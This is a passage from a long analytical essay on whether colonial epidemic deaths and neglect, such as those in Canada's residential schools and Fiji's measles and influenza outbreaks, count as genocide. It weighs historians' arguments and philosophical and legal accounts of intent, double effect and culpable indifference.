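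He also explained how the schools spread the disease. In winter, staff kept double windows shut for at least seven months to save fuel, and children spent ten hours a night in crowded dormitories where the air was foul within fifteen minutes. Some had tuberculosis of the lungs or lymph glands. At one school on the Blackfoot reserve, all but three pupils were under a doctor's care.

Government funding made it more likely that schools would admit sick children. In 1892 the cabinet replaced full funding with a fixed grant for each pupil, expressly to make the schools spend less. The High River school had been costing $185.55 a year per child, and its grant was $130. Principals lost money if they could not fill their places, and Bryce was not surprised that schools short of pupils had admitted children who were already ill.

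Doctors in 1907 had no drug that cured tuberculosis, but they knew that infected people should sleep apart and that fresh air helped. Bryce met one principal who left the windows of his poor building open all night and said that nobody had been ill for eighteen months. One man's claim is weak medical evidence, but it shows that the precaution cost only some fuel and blankets. Excluding infectious children would have cost the schools their grants unless the government changed the rules, and treating them properly would have cost much more.

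In his report, Bryce called for "an immediate remedy" for the lack of ventilation, as well as physical exercise and better records, and said that only "peremptory instructions" on handling infectious pupils would remove the danger. Newspapers across the country covered his findings. Open History Seminar's *Residential Schools* describes the government's changes as "modest and ineffective", and says that Duncan Campbell Scott, later the department's senior official, ignored the warnings. After retiring in 1921, Bryce embarrassed the government with a book accusing it of indifference to Indigenous children's lives, but the book changed little.

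Before 1907, senior officials could say with some justice that their own doctors had not warned them. Bryce found that the schools' monthly and yearly reports had hidden the true situation, and that even physicians played down the risk of infection. An official who relied on those reports may have been only negligent. Anyone who read Bryce's report and kept filling the same dormitories was at least reckless. He could also be practically certain that some children would die of infections they caught there, even if he could not say which ones, and that is close to knowledge. Nothing in Bryce's report suggests that officials wanted the children dead, and later Canadian findings of genocide rest on more than these deaths.

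### When officials have already had a warning

Suppose the official who marched the camp in winter without thinking about disease gives the same order the next year for another camp with smallpox. He has seen three hundred people die, so he can no longer say that the danger did not occur to him. If he hopes for better luck, he is reckless, and after a third march with the same result he can hardly expect anything else. Repetition moves him from negligence towards knowledge, but it does not make the deaths his purpose, because he may still want only the grazing land.

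Governments seldom repeat a failure exactly, because the people in charge change. Fiji tightened its quarantine rules after 1875 and had a full quarantine law by 1911, so its government had learned something. Influenza still reached Fiji in November 1918, on the Talune's return voyage, and killed about 9,000 people, 5 per cent of the population. Halter and colleagues see a close repetition of the measles disaster, but the officials of 1918 were not the men who had met the Dido, the ship that brought measles in 1875, and they did quarantine the Talune on its outward voyage.

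The large gap in their quarantine is more damning than the repetition itself. They kept passengers and crew on board but let Fijian labourers unload the cargo and, as was usual, sail on with the ship to Samoa and Tonga. Within days of leaving Apia, 70 of the 85 labourers were ill, and fifteen died after returning to Suva. Officials who thought the ship dangerous enough to isolate could not easily claim that they had foreseen no danger to the labourers they sent aboard.

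In Samoa's case, the commissioners thought it "common knowledge" that measles had killed enormous numbers of Pacific islanders, and said that doctors at least should have known how vulnerable these populations were. Atkinson's inexperience counts in his favour. If a government has fifty years of warnings in its files but sends out a port doctor who has heard none of them, more of the blame belongs to the superiors who gave him no instructions.

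The department in Ottawa had no such excuse. Bryce addressed his report to its senior official, Frank Pedley, and described schools that the department paid for and could inspect whenever it liked. It could have acted on his report each time new pupils arrived. Officials may have balked at the cost of hospitals or at a quarrel with the churches, but those were poor reasons for leaving the windows shut.

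## Scholars' disagreement over genocide without a plan to destroy

Officials in Victoria and Ottawa let many people die when they could have protected them. The tribunals read the Genocide Convention as requiring an aim to destroy the group, so on their reading most of those officials did not commit genocide. Some scholars accept that result, while others think it shows that the definition does not fit colonial history. The two sides often agree about what happened and what people died of, but disagree about how much purpose genocide requires and whose purpose counts.

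### Lemkin's colonial cases

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, introduced the word "genocide" in a 1944 book on Nazi rule in Europe. McDonnell and Moses (2005), in *Raphael Lemkin as historian of genocide in the Americas*, use his unpublished manuscripts to show that colonialism was close to the centre of the idea, though many people assume from the book's subject that he designed the word to describe the Holocaust. Lemkin was planning a world history of genocide, and his list of modern cases included the Aztecs, the Incas, the Herero of south-west Africa, the Tasmanians and the Maori. His 1944 book described two phases of genocide, in which an oppressor destroys a group's "national pattern" and then imposes his own, and this description fits a settler colony at least as well as an occupied European country.

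Lemkin counted much more than massacre as genocide. He classed working people to death as a physical method, separating families as a biological one, and forced conversion and the destruction of temples as cultural ones. He knew that Spain had no coordinated plan to destroy the peoples of the Americas and that the crown had tried to restrain the colonists. He therefore looked for intent in particular people and places. He thought the royal administrators were perhaps the most to blame, because they had the power to enforce the king's orders and owned slaves themselves.

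Raphael Lemkin's manuscripts are unclear about indifference, so scholars on either side can find support in them. In one passage he distinguishes the wilful destruction of a group from an intent that was "merely self-gratification with complete disregard for the group", and gives widespread looting as an example of the second. He thus treats something very close to culpable indifference as a form of the perpetrators' intent. Elsewhere he hesitates to blame Hernán Cortés for the cultural harm of having Aztec girls baptised, because Cortés may not have meant to cause it.

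Lemkin's surviving chapters on Spanish America mention disease only once, when he attributes the decline of the Maya to smallpox as well as Spanish cruelty. He knew that disease mattered elsewhere. He wrote that many Tasmanians had died of "the white men's diseases", and he blamed a great many deaths on the policy of putting people used to the open air into clothes and houses. McDonnell and Moses attribute his neglect of disease in Spanish America to his reliance on Bartolomé de Las Casas, who blamed the deaths there on Spanish atrocities and inflated his numbers to persuade the crown. They think Lemkin would have sided with the historians who say that colonists made the epidemics worse. This is a reasonable guess, because he counted slavery's effect on the birth rate as a method of genocide.

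Lemkin's broad concept of genocide can explain why a people might disappear even if many of its members survive. Adam Muller, in Murray's *Understanding Atrocities*, argues that the states that drafted the Convention dropped cultural genocide largely because they feared charges over their own colonies. If so, the treaty's omission of cultural genocide is weak evidence that destroying a culture is a lesser wrong. But Lemkin was too quick to declare cultures dead. He thought of culture mainly as high culture, and wrote that the Maya's heritage was irrevocably lost even though, by his own count, a million people still spoke Mayan dialects.

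### Lewy and Katz on unintended epidemics

The political scientist Guenter Lewy argues that the epidemics, however many people they killed, were a tragedy and not genocide, because genocide requires intent to destroy a group and Europeans introduced the diseases inadvertently. In an essay reprinted by History News Network as *Were American Indians the Victims of Genocide?*, he accepts that only about 250,000 Native Americans were left in the United States by the end of the nineteenth century, and he attributes 75 to 90 per cent of all Indian deaths to disease.

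Steven Katz, a scholar of the Holocaust, takes the same view. In a passage that McDonnell and Moses quote, he writes that microbes were "almost without exception" the cause of mass death, and that these deaths often went against the colonisers' own interests. In the full title of his 2020 article *Comparing causes of death in the Holocaust*, he calls the fate of Spanish America's Indigenous peoples a "tragedy".

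Katz's point about interests is the best evidence for this position. Landowners who needed labourers and missionaries who wanted converts lost by every death. Lewy applies this point to the Franciscan missions in California, where crowding, bad air and poor food helped disease to spread. He argues that the friars wanted their converts to live but knew little about how to save them. By contrast, the Nazis knew exactly what was happening in the ghettos and deliberately withheld food and medicine.

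The argument is much stronger for the first epidemics than for later ones. Lewy says nobody can blame Europeans for not knowing what medical science discovered centuries later. But the officials who cleared the camps at Victoria in 1862 knew smallpox was contagious, so their ignorance of germs does not excuse them. Colonists who wanted land also had less reason than landowners or friars to keep the people living on it alive.

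Lewy and Katz also require more than the law does. Lewy takes the words "as such" to mean that the perpetrator's motive must be to end the group as a national, ethnic, racial or religious one, whereas the tribunals separate intent from motive. Katz requires an intention to exterminate the whole group, which would exclude the massacre at Srebrenica. The historian Dirk Moses calls this definition "extremely restrictive" in *An antipodean genocide?* (2000).

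Katz is partly trying to protect the memory of the Holocaust. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Holocaust Analogy Inaccurate, Katz Says*, he told a Harvard audience that likening Native Americans' suffering to that of the Jews under Hitler damages that memory. In *The Holocaust and New World Slavery* (2019), he calls the comparison of colonial history with the Holocaust poorly informed and unsound in method. But an event can be genocide without resembling the Holocaust, even if he is right that the two cases differ greatly. Moses argues that scholars of the Holocaust and of Indigenous genocide both hold their positions dogmatically because each community is close to the victims it studies.

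### Madley and Ostler on particular campaigns

Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) limits the charge of genocide to California between 1846 and the early 1870s, when the Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000. Madley examined each reported killing and counted between about 9,500 and 16,000 people killed by non-Indians, many of them in massacres. On these figures, direct killing accounts for roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the fall, and disease, hunger, forced labour and a lower birth rate account for most of the rest. He bases his finding of genocide on the killings and on official support for them. The state legislature raised money for militia expeditions, and the federal government later repaid much of the cost. In 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, told legislators to expect a war of extermination "until the Indian race becomes extinct".

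Lewy describes attacks around Humboldt Bay in February 1860 that killed nearly 300 people in one day. He concedes that some massacres in California might show genocidal intent, because the killers and their supporters openly wanted to destroy the Indians. He also allows that the massacre at Sand Creek, in Colorado, might qualify as genocide if a court judged intent within a small area.

Lewy and Madley disagree mainly about the government's role. Lewy blames settlers and undisciplined volunteers, and cites an 1859 letter in which Governor John Weller told a volunteer commander to spare women and children. Madley's evidence about state funding is stronger than that letter, because a state that pays for expeditions year after year, knowing how they end, is doing more than failing to control its frontier.

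Jeffrey Ostler's *Surviving Genocide* (2019) covers the eastern United States up to the Civil War. He argues that American officials regarded a war of extermination as a legitimate choice against nations that refused to give up land, so genocide was a policy option even when they preferred treaties. He is more careful about the removals of the 1830s, because their defenders said removal would save the Indians from destruction. That defence became less believable when officials continued the removals after the first ones had killed large numbers of people. But their persistence is better evidence that they knew removal would kill than that they aimed to destroy the Indians, so this part of Ostler's case is the most open to dispute under the tribunals' test.

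This approach relies on evidence about identifiable people and suits the history of regions that colonists did not control. McDonnell and Moses point out that after two centuries of settlement, Europeans dominated only a strip about 200 miles wide along North America's eastern seaboard. They also doubt that the history of New Spain supports a charge of genocide covering its whole population and the whole colonial period.

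Deciding where a campaign ends is difficult. When a family flees a massacre and starves in the hills, their deaths are part of the campaign if the attackers counted on hunger to kill those who escaped. If the attackers never considered hunger, the deaths are still a result of the genocide, though perhaps not an intended part of it.

### Barta, Wolfe and the structure of settlement

The Australian historian Tony Barta looked for genocide in the relation between settlers and Aboriginal people. His 1987 essay "Relations of Genocide" draws on Karl Marx, who held that employers exploit workers because of their positions in an economy, whether or not any employer is cruel. In Barta's version, as Moses summarises it, settlers violently took Aboriginal people's land, and the terms of settlement then condemned those people to die. This relation included kind settlers as well as murderous ones.

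The history of Australian wool supports his case. Governor Phillip had orders to "conciliate" the people around Sydney, and officials at first imagined small farms where Aboriginal people might also settle. In 1822, Moses writes, Britain cut the duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool. Large sheep runs replaced the small farms and took the land where Aboriginal people hunted. Nobody who voted on the wool duty had to think about those people. This explains why colonies with different governors and well-meant instructions so often ended with the same result.

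Patrick Wolfe made a related argument in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). Settlers want land, he argued, and the people already living on it are in the way. This produces a "logic of elimination" that can work through killing, expulsion, the removal of children or intermarriage. He used this logic to explain why American law treated Black and Indigenous people differently. Slave owners gained from a growing enslaved population, so anyone with a Black ancestor counted as Black. Settlers gained if fewer people counted as Indian, so marriage outside the group could end a person's claim to belong to it. He thought settler colonialism always tends to eliminate Indigenous peoples but is not always genocidal.

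Other scholars write of genocide by attrition, in which hunger, disease and exposure kill a group over months or years. Helen Fein, a sociologist, applied the term in 1997 to the Warsaw ghetto, Cambodia and Sudan. Attrition is a method that a perpetrator can use on purpose, so accepting Fein's account does not require accepting Barta's. The concept is useful for colonial cases because it directs attention to food, shelter and medical care.

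*Political economy of genocide in Australia*, though sympathetic to Barta and Wolfe, calls their suggestion that such structures still operate in Australia "a distinct minority opinion" among genocide scholars. Moses raised the main objection in 2000. He argued that genocide is the murder of a group, not its manslaughter, so somebody has to intend it. Barta himself had conceded that, on his analysis, perhaps nobody was directly responsible.

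Moses proposed a middle course. He argued that British settlement was bound to kill many Aboriginal people and break up their societies, but that it became genocide only at particular moments, when resistance threatened the pastoral economy and settlers and governments began to want whole peoples gone. He also pointed out that "Aborigines" were hundreds of separate peoples. If settlers deliberately wiped out one of them, that was genocide even if they spared the others, just as exterminating the Slovenians would be genocide even if nobody meant to kill all Europeans. By that reasoning, he wrote, Australia may have had more genocides than any other country.

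### Stannard on disease and violence

David Stannard's *American Holocaust* (1992) applies the word "genocide" to the whole hemisphere. He writes that "violence, disease, and despair" killed nearly eight million people on Hispaniola, a figure near the top of the published estimates. His central argument, quoted by McDonnell and Moses, is that disease and genocide were "interdependent forces", each making the other more destructive. He therefore sees no sense in subtracting the deaths from disease and judging only the rest.

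Stannard's best argument, as Lewy reports it, is that historians should count Indians who died of introduced diseases as victims of genocide, just as they count Jews who died of typhus and hunger in the ghettos among the victims of the Holocaust. But the Germans who ran the ghettos wanted the inmates to die, so the comparison proves only that death by disease can be part of a genocide, not that it was part of one in the Americas. Stannard needs separate evidence of such a purpose for each colony, and he has it for some massacres but not for the epidemics as a whole.

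His causal claim is sounder than the conclusion he draws from it. Edwards and Kelton later made a similar case about the conditions colonists created, without having to treat every death as part of one genocide. An essay excerpted on Bunk notes that Indigenous scholars had long disputed the idea that biology doomed their ancestors, though few paid attention.

### Moses's case against the concept

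By 2021 Moses had come to see the concept of genocide as part of the problem. In *The Problems of Genocide* he argues that lawyers and the public have made genocide the "crime of crimes" and modelled it on the Holocaust, as an attack on innocent people out of hatred for who they are. Governments that kill civilians for strategic reasons, through bombing, blockade or the suppression of a revolt, can then truthfully say that they are not committing genocide, which makes their acts seem less serious. He would focus on what he calls permanent security, a state's attempt to make itself safe from every future threat, which leads it to kill people who have done nothing yet.

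This fits some colonial violence well. Settlers who killed children because the children would grow up to be enemies were seeking that sort of safety. It also helps explain why people put so much effort into proving that an episode was genocide, when a finding of murder or extermination ought to be bad enough.

Critics answer that permanent security is too vague for a court to apply, and that abandoning a crime established by treaty would harm victims more than it helped them. Moses could reply that the treaty has done little for the victims of bombing. A narrower problem is that his category, based on a state's fear of threats, would leave out colonial epidemic deaths caused by carelessness or indifference, much as genocide does. When Layard let measles ashore in Fiji, for example, he was not trying to protect the colony from a threat.

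### Whether a society can intend what no member intends

An organised group can do something that none of its members planned. Suppose a colony's three commissioners vote on three measures against a people in a valley: closing the hunting grounds, stopping the rations and forbidding anyone to leave.

| | Close the hunting grounds | Stop the rations | Forbid anyone to leave | How he thinks people will survive |
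|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commissioner | Yes | Yes | No | By leaving |
| Second commissioner | No | Yes | Yes | By hunting |
| Third commissioner | Yes | No | Yes | On rations |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes | They cannot |

Each of the three measures passes by two votes to one. Together they kill everyone in the valley, though each commissioner voted for only two of them and thought those two left a way to live. It would be odd to say that the commission intended the destruction on the day of the vote. But suppose it meets every spring, reads the reports of deaths, and adds a new prohibition whenever the survivors find another source of food. Its conduct is then directed at their destruction, and all three members know what they are doing, even if each tells himself that he is only being consistent.

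A government can have a purpose that differs from the private wishes of its members because it has a procedure for making and correcting decisions. A frontier society of settlers, missionaries and wool merchants has no such procedure. Wolfe could answer that settlers did correct themselves, since they turned to removal or assimilation where killing was no longer practical. But their demand for land stayed constant through those changes. If the people living on the land had moved away and prospered elsewhere, most settlers would have had what they wanted. This suggests that the society was organised to take land regardless of the harm to those people, and that their deaths were not its aim.

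### What the word would mark without intent

If genocide meant only the destruction of a people by human action, it would cover both a trader who unknowingly carried smallpox to a small community and a governor who ordered the massacre of one. Calling an event genocide would then not imply that anyone was to blame, but readers would still take it as an accusation because that is how people use the word.

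Muller offers the best reply. He sees the special harm of genocide as the loss of a people, with its institutions and its way of recognising its own members, beyond the deaths of individuals. That loss is the same whether or not anyone wanted it, so a word for it would still describe something that "mass death" leaves out. But the word would describe a harm, and someone would still have to establish separately who had done wrong and how badly.

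Ordinary criminal law avoids this choice because it has "manslaughter" as well as "murder". There is no established word for the reckless or negligent destruction of a people. "Extermination" comes closest, but it concerns the number of deaths rather than the survival of the group. This gap probably explains some of the pressure to widen the meaning of "genocide". A new term for the lesser offence would preserve the distinction Moses drew in 2000, but it would carry less weight in public than "genocide", and many people who use that word choose it for its weight.

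### Whether the strict view rewards silence

A rule that requires purpose seems to favour people who leave no record of their aims. Jean-Paul Sartre argued in the late 1960s, as Moses recounts, that after the Holocaust no government could be expected to announce a genocide, so observers had to find the intention in the facts. Lewy gives a good deal of weight to the absence of such announcements, noting that nobody ordered the army to exterminate the Plains Indians and that no federal official seriously proposed extermination. The strict definition does not require this approach, because a court can infer intent from a pattern of conduct, and a historian can do the same for a militia.

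Governments can also leave the killing to others. Lewy treats Sand Creek as the work of local volunteers, not official policy. If that were enough to clear a government, governments would have a reason to keep the army away and let volunteers do the killing. It is better to ask whether officials armed or paid the killers, or protected them afterwards.

Lowering the standard for genocide from purpose to knowledge makes it more useful for officials not to know about deaths. Suppose a governor tells his doctors to stop reporting deaths on a reserve. He gains nothing from this under a test of purpose, because if the deaths were not his aim, he would not be guilty even after reading every report. He might gain a great deal under Greenawalt's test, which is based on what he knew, unless the court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Prindle Institute's *The Question of Genocide in Australian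 History* raises the harder problem of a state that does not seek an outcome but fails to stop the activities that cause it. Under the strict view, such a state is not guilty of genocide whether it knew or not, so the objection should be that this view excuses indifference, informed or not.

### How two official inquiries chose

Canada's National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women and Girls reported in June 2019 that the violence amounted to genocide. Years earlier the commentator Michael Melanson, whom Muller discusses, had objected that people the victims knew had committed most of the murders, so the state could not have intended them. The inquiry answered in a separate legal analysis, arguing that genocide can consist of omissions as well as acts, and that many policies spread over generations, from residential schools to poor policing, can add up to a single wrong. Since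 a state has no mind, the inquiry looked for intent in the state's policies and pattern of conduct. It found "serious reasons to believe" that Canada had committed genocide, a much lower standard than the fully conclusive evidence the International Court of Justice requires.

The inquiry was right that a state's responsibility does not depend on finding one guilty official, but its treatment of intent is less convincing. Adding policies together shows how they could destroy a people, but a court would also ask whether neglect, racism or a wish to assimilate explains them equally well. The inquiry partly answered that objection by reading "destroy" to include destroying a group as a social unit, which the tribunals have mostly declined to do. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accepted the finding of genocide. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda during the genocide,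 was uncomfortable with it because he understood genocide as a government's deliberate attempt to exterminate a people.

The Yoorrook Justice Commission, an Aboriginal-led royal commission in the Australian state of Victoria, reported in July 2025. It found that by 1851 Victoria's Indigenous population had fallen from about 60,000 to 15,000 in less than twenty years, and that the causes included disease, mass killing, sexual violence and child removal. It called this genocide, describing it as a "coordinated plan of different actions" aimed at destroying the foundations of Indigenous peoples' lives.

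Those words are adapted from Lemkin's 1944 definition. They let the commission include cultural destruction, which the Convention leaves out, but they also commit it to claiming that there was a coordinated plan, which Barta and Wolfe did not need to claim. Such a plan is harder to prove than a structure, and McDonnell and Moses denied that there was one in Spanish America, though they reported that Lemkin found genocide there. The commission could point to laws and policies that served settlement over many decades. The deaths from disease are the hardest to attribute to a plan, because smallpox had reached the region before the main wave of settlers came in the 1830s. Three of the five commissioners did not approve including the key findings in the final report. They gave no reasons in it, so they may have objected to the finding of genocide or to something else.

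## Whether indifference is less culpable than hostility

Many officials who let colonised people die did not intend their deaths, but may still have been as much to blame as someone who wanted those people dead. The best-known reason for thinking them less to blame is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm a person intends is harder to justify than harm they only foresee.

### The doctrine of double effect

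Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, used the idea to defend killing in self-defence. One blow can save the defender's life and kill his attacker, and Aquinas thought it lawful if the defender intended only to save himself and used no more force than he needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a fuller version by Joseph Mangan from 1949. On his account, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

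1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not his means to the good one.
4. He has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. The doctrine forbids the first attack and may permit the second. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that it is not enough to not intend the deaths, and that people who foresee such harm must also accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

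### What the doctrine would excuse in the colonial record

The doctrine would excuse very little of it. The official in version (b) of the march does not intend the three hundred deaths, but he permits them for the sake of grazing land, which is not nearly a grave enough reason. He also fails the condition that the act be good or neutral in itself, because he is driving people off their own land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and cannot defend himself by saying he only wanted to relieve the pain.

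Most of the real officials do no better. A season's trade was not a grave enough reason to take smallpox up the Missouri, nor was the risk of offending a chief grave enough to justify letting measles into Fiji. The authorities at Victoria had a better reason, the safety of a town, but they fail Walzer's test because they evicted infected people they could have quarantined.

Even if Lewis Cass chose which peoples to vaccinate by their usefulness, he is harder to judge because he failed to prevent deaths rather than causing them. The doctrine of double effect does not address that difference, so someone who thinks letting people die is less bad than killing them needs a separate argument.

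### How close a means can be to a death

Applying the doctrine means separating a person's means from the side effects of those means, which can be very hard. Suppose someone at Fort Pitt said that he had wanted the besiegers too sick to fight and that any deaths were a side effect. The official in version (a) might even say that he needed only to prevent anyone from claiming the land back, and that the deaths were a side effect of that. Most people would reject these excuses, but it is difficult to state a rule that rejects them without changing the doctrine's verdicts in its standard cases. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. For example, Catholic writers have long held that a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but may not perform an abortion to save her life. Critics reply that the death of the fetus could count as a means in both operations, or as a side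 effect in both.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. He called this direct agency, and thought that harm from it needs a stronger justification even if the agent does not intend the harm. A forced removal seems to meet his definition, because the official moves people to clear the land and the move kills them. The captain of the St. Peter's had no use for the Mandan's involvement in anything that infected them, so his agency would be indirect. Quinn's distinction therefore counts against evictions more heavily than the traditional doctrine does. But direct agency also includes many acts that most people accept, such as risky surgery on a dying patient, so it cannot be wrong in itself.

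### Whether intent makes the act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon denied that a person's intention determines whether he may do something. Thomson thought it absurd that a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs should have to examine his own motives. She thought the answer depends on what the bombs will hit and why the attack is needed. An official deciding whether to order the march is in the same position. The smallpox, the cold and the people's right to the land make the order wrong whether he hopes for deaths or regrets them.

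Scanlon still thought intention was important to how we judge the person. Antill (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, quotes Scanlon's view that causing harm intentionally and causing it negligently are both generally impermissible, but differ in "the kind of fault that is involved".

A defender of double effect could answer that the official who wants deaths will do further harm if the marchers survive. That is true, but those acts would be wrong for reasons of their own. Thomson and Scanlon have the stronger argument about the march, because we can tell, without knowing the official's motive, that he must not give the order. According to Antill, philosophers agree much more widely that intention affects blame than that it affects permissibility.

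### Bratman's three marks of intention

Blaming an official for an intention requires some way to tell what he intended. The philosopher Michael Bratman approached this through a comparison of two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces to earlier work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. He argued that someone who intends a result works out how to bring it about, rules out plans that would prevent it, and adjusts what he does if the result becomes less likely.

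Bratman's terror bomber intends to kill children to demoralise the enemy. He has to find out when they will be at school, he cannot approve a troop movement that would cause the town to evacuate them, and he must change his target if they leave. The strategic bomber expects the same children to die, but his target is the munitions factory next door, so he does none of this and his plan stays the same if they leave.

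The official in version (a) shows all three marks. He chooses the coldest month, refuses to let a doctor join the column because a doctor would save people, and orders a longer route if too many are surviving. The official in version (b) might also refuse the doctor, but because of the fee. A historian who finds a record of the refusal therefore still needs to know the reason for it.

### A numerical test

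Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express a similar idea mathematically. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether the official evicts and how many people die, and equations for how one variable affects another. They also assign the agent probabilities and a value for each overall outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a set of results if some alternative would suit him at least as well as his act, were those results fixed as the act would have made them. The set must also be the smallest one that takes away his reason to act. To intend a particular result, he must think it possible and value it at least as highly as any other result he thinks possible. Under this last condition, a surgeon who operates to affect whether a patient lives does not intend the patient's death, even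 if it happens, because he values the patient's survival more.

Suppose the official gains land worth 10 to him if he evicts the people in the camp, but 300 of them die as a result. He counts each death as a loss of 0.01. Leaving the people alone is worth 0 to him, and evicting them is worth 10 − (300 × 0.01) = 7, so he evicts them.

If he could get the land without evicting anyone, that would be worth 10, and he would leave the people alone. He therefore intends to get the land. If the same 300 people would die whatever he did, evicting them would be worth 7 and leaving them alone −3, so he would still evict. Their deaths give him no reason to act, so he does not intend them. If nobody were going to die, evicting would be worth 10, and he would do it more readily.

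He would stop only if he counted each death as a loss of more than 10 ÷ 300, or about 0.033. He counts it as 0.01, less than a third of that, which is one measure of his indifference. At that weight, he would go ahead even if 999 of the thousand people in the camp were going to die.

The measure depends on how much he wants the land. If the land were worth 100 to him, he could count each death as a loss of 0.3 and still evict. A better test is whether he takes easy precautions. Suppose that waiting until spring would mean a loss of 1 to him and reduce the deaths to 10. Waiting would be worth 10 − 1 − 0.1 = 8.9, so this official would wait. An official who refused to wait must count each death as a loss of less than 1 ÷ 290, or about 0.0034, a tenth of the weight that would have stopped the eviction. Nobody can get such numbers from a colonial archive, but the comparison explains why an officer's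 refusal to spend an hour taking passengers' temperatures would be such strong evidence of indifference if he knew what the checks might prevent.

By contrast, a man who gives infected blankets to besiegers to end a siege intends their deaths, even if he gives those deaths no weight in themselves. Suppose he values the blankets at 1 and the end of the siege at 10, and the siege will end only if the besiegers die. He gains 9 if the gift kills them. He would have no reason to give the blankets away if they could not kill anyone or if the besiegers were about to die anyway, so his purpose in giving them is to cause the deaths.

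The answer changes if sickness alone would end the siege. If the model has separate variables for infection and death, a person who spreads smallpox to end the siege intends the infection but not the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where a trolley will kill five people unless it hits a man on a side track. If the model separates hitting the man from killing him, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the hit. If the model treats them as one event, that person intends the death. They think it right to combine the two if the person cannot even imagine one without the other. Someone at Fort Pitt could easily imagine a besieger recovering from smallpox, because many people did. The model therefore doesn't solve the problem of closeness, though a person who meant to infect others with a disease he knew was often fatal would have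 a poor defence either way.

The formal definition also distinguishes the indifferent official from a hostile one who would have evicted the people anyway. In each row below, eviction gains the same land and causes the same 300 deaths.

| How he counts each death | Value of evicting | Value of the land with nobody evicted | Does he intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 0.01 | 7 | 10 | No |
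| Nothing | 10 | 10 | No |
| A gain of 0.01 | 13 | 10 | Yes |

The official in the last row would still evict if nobody died, since the land alone is reason enough. But getting the land some other way would not satisfy him, because he also wants the deaths. He intends both results. If we judged his intent only by whether he would have acted without the deaths, we would wrongly conclude that he did not intend them.

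### Indifference as a fault in its own right

*Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons 2014) defines indifference in the criminal law as a lack of proper concern for other people's rights and interests, which can be mild or extreme. Indifference in this sense does not mean having no preference either way. By this definition, all three officials in the table are culpably indifferent or worse, including the one who counts each death as a small loss.

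Simons thinks a person's feelings matter in criminal law only if they affect what he does. An official who weeps over the casualty list but orders the next march unchanged is as indifferent as one who never reads it. Similarly, a driver who privately hopes a pedestrian will die deserves no extra punishment if the hope doesn't affect how he drives.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff bases recklessness on what he calls practical indifference, the indifference to other people's interests that a person's actions display. In *Criminal Attempts*, a chapter of his book *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, he writes that someone can show it by taking a risk he has noticed or by failing to notice one. On this view, the official in version (d), who never thinks of disease although people in the camp are visibly sick, may be reckless and not just negligent if he failed to think of it because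 they did not matter to him. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff distinguishes this indifference from the practical hostility shown by an attack, which he describes as an attempt to do harm, while a person can endanger someone without attacking him.

According to Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan take the opposite view and hold that nobody deserves punishment unless he was aware of the risk. Their rule is fairer to people who are merely slow or badly informed. But it would excuse someone whose contempt kept him from noticing a danger he would have seen at once if his own family had been in the camp. Simons gives an example that supports Duff. A manufacturer that studies a product's risks and slightly misjudges them is less culpable than one that does no research because it is in a hurry to sell.

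### Extreme indifference and wilful blindness in the law

American law treats some indifferent killers as murderers. Under section 210.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Courts have applied this kind of rule to people who fired into occupied houses or played Russian roulette with someone else. Simons adds the case of a torturer who wants to keep his victim alive for his own pleasure but knows the torture may kill him. If the victim dies, the torturer neither intended the death nor was certain it would happen, but hardly anyone would think him less guilty than an ordinary murderer.

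The Code's drafters wrote in their commentary that purposeful and knowing killings are murder because they show the same indifference to life. Simons disagrees, because he thinks someone who kills on purpose commits himself personally to an evil, whereas someone who kills knowingly or recklessly gives other people's rights too little weight. If he is right, the two faults are different, though the law may sometimes punish them equally.

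Other American statutes punish killing through indifference much less severely than premeditated killing. Antill describes how Minnesota convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin, who knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes, of third-degree murder among other crimes. That offence requires "a depraved mind, without regard for human life" and carries up to 25 years in prison, while premeditated murder carries life. Federal guidelines recommend life for first-degree murder and start at 27 to 33 months for reckless involuntary manslaughter.

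Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. In one of Simons's examples, a man carries a locked box for someone he knows to be a drug dealer, and has the key but does not look inside. Many courts treat him as knowing what was in the box, because he suspected the truth and avoided an easy check. The same rule could apply to an official who declines to have the sick in the camp examined, though it would establish only that he knew of the infection, not that he was certain people would die.

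The opposite danger is treating every predictable death as a knowing killing. Simons points out that a large enough business can be statistically certain that its activities will cause some harm, however carefully it acts. The department that ran Canada's residential schools could have said that some pupils would die of tuberculosis wherever they lived. But Simons allows an exception for someone who knowingly imposes a high, concentrated risk on particular people, and the case of the children sleeping in those sealed dormitories fits it well.

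### Whether indifference can be as bad as hostility

One argument that hostility is worse than indifference is that a hostile person pursues his victims, like an official who sends soldiers to stop a mission from feeding them. Antill, who rejects the law's usual ranking of purpose above recklessness, states the case for that ranking fairly. A fence around the victim can stop someone who merely tolerates harm, but someone who needs the victim harmed will look for a way past it.

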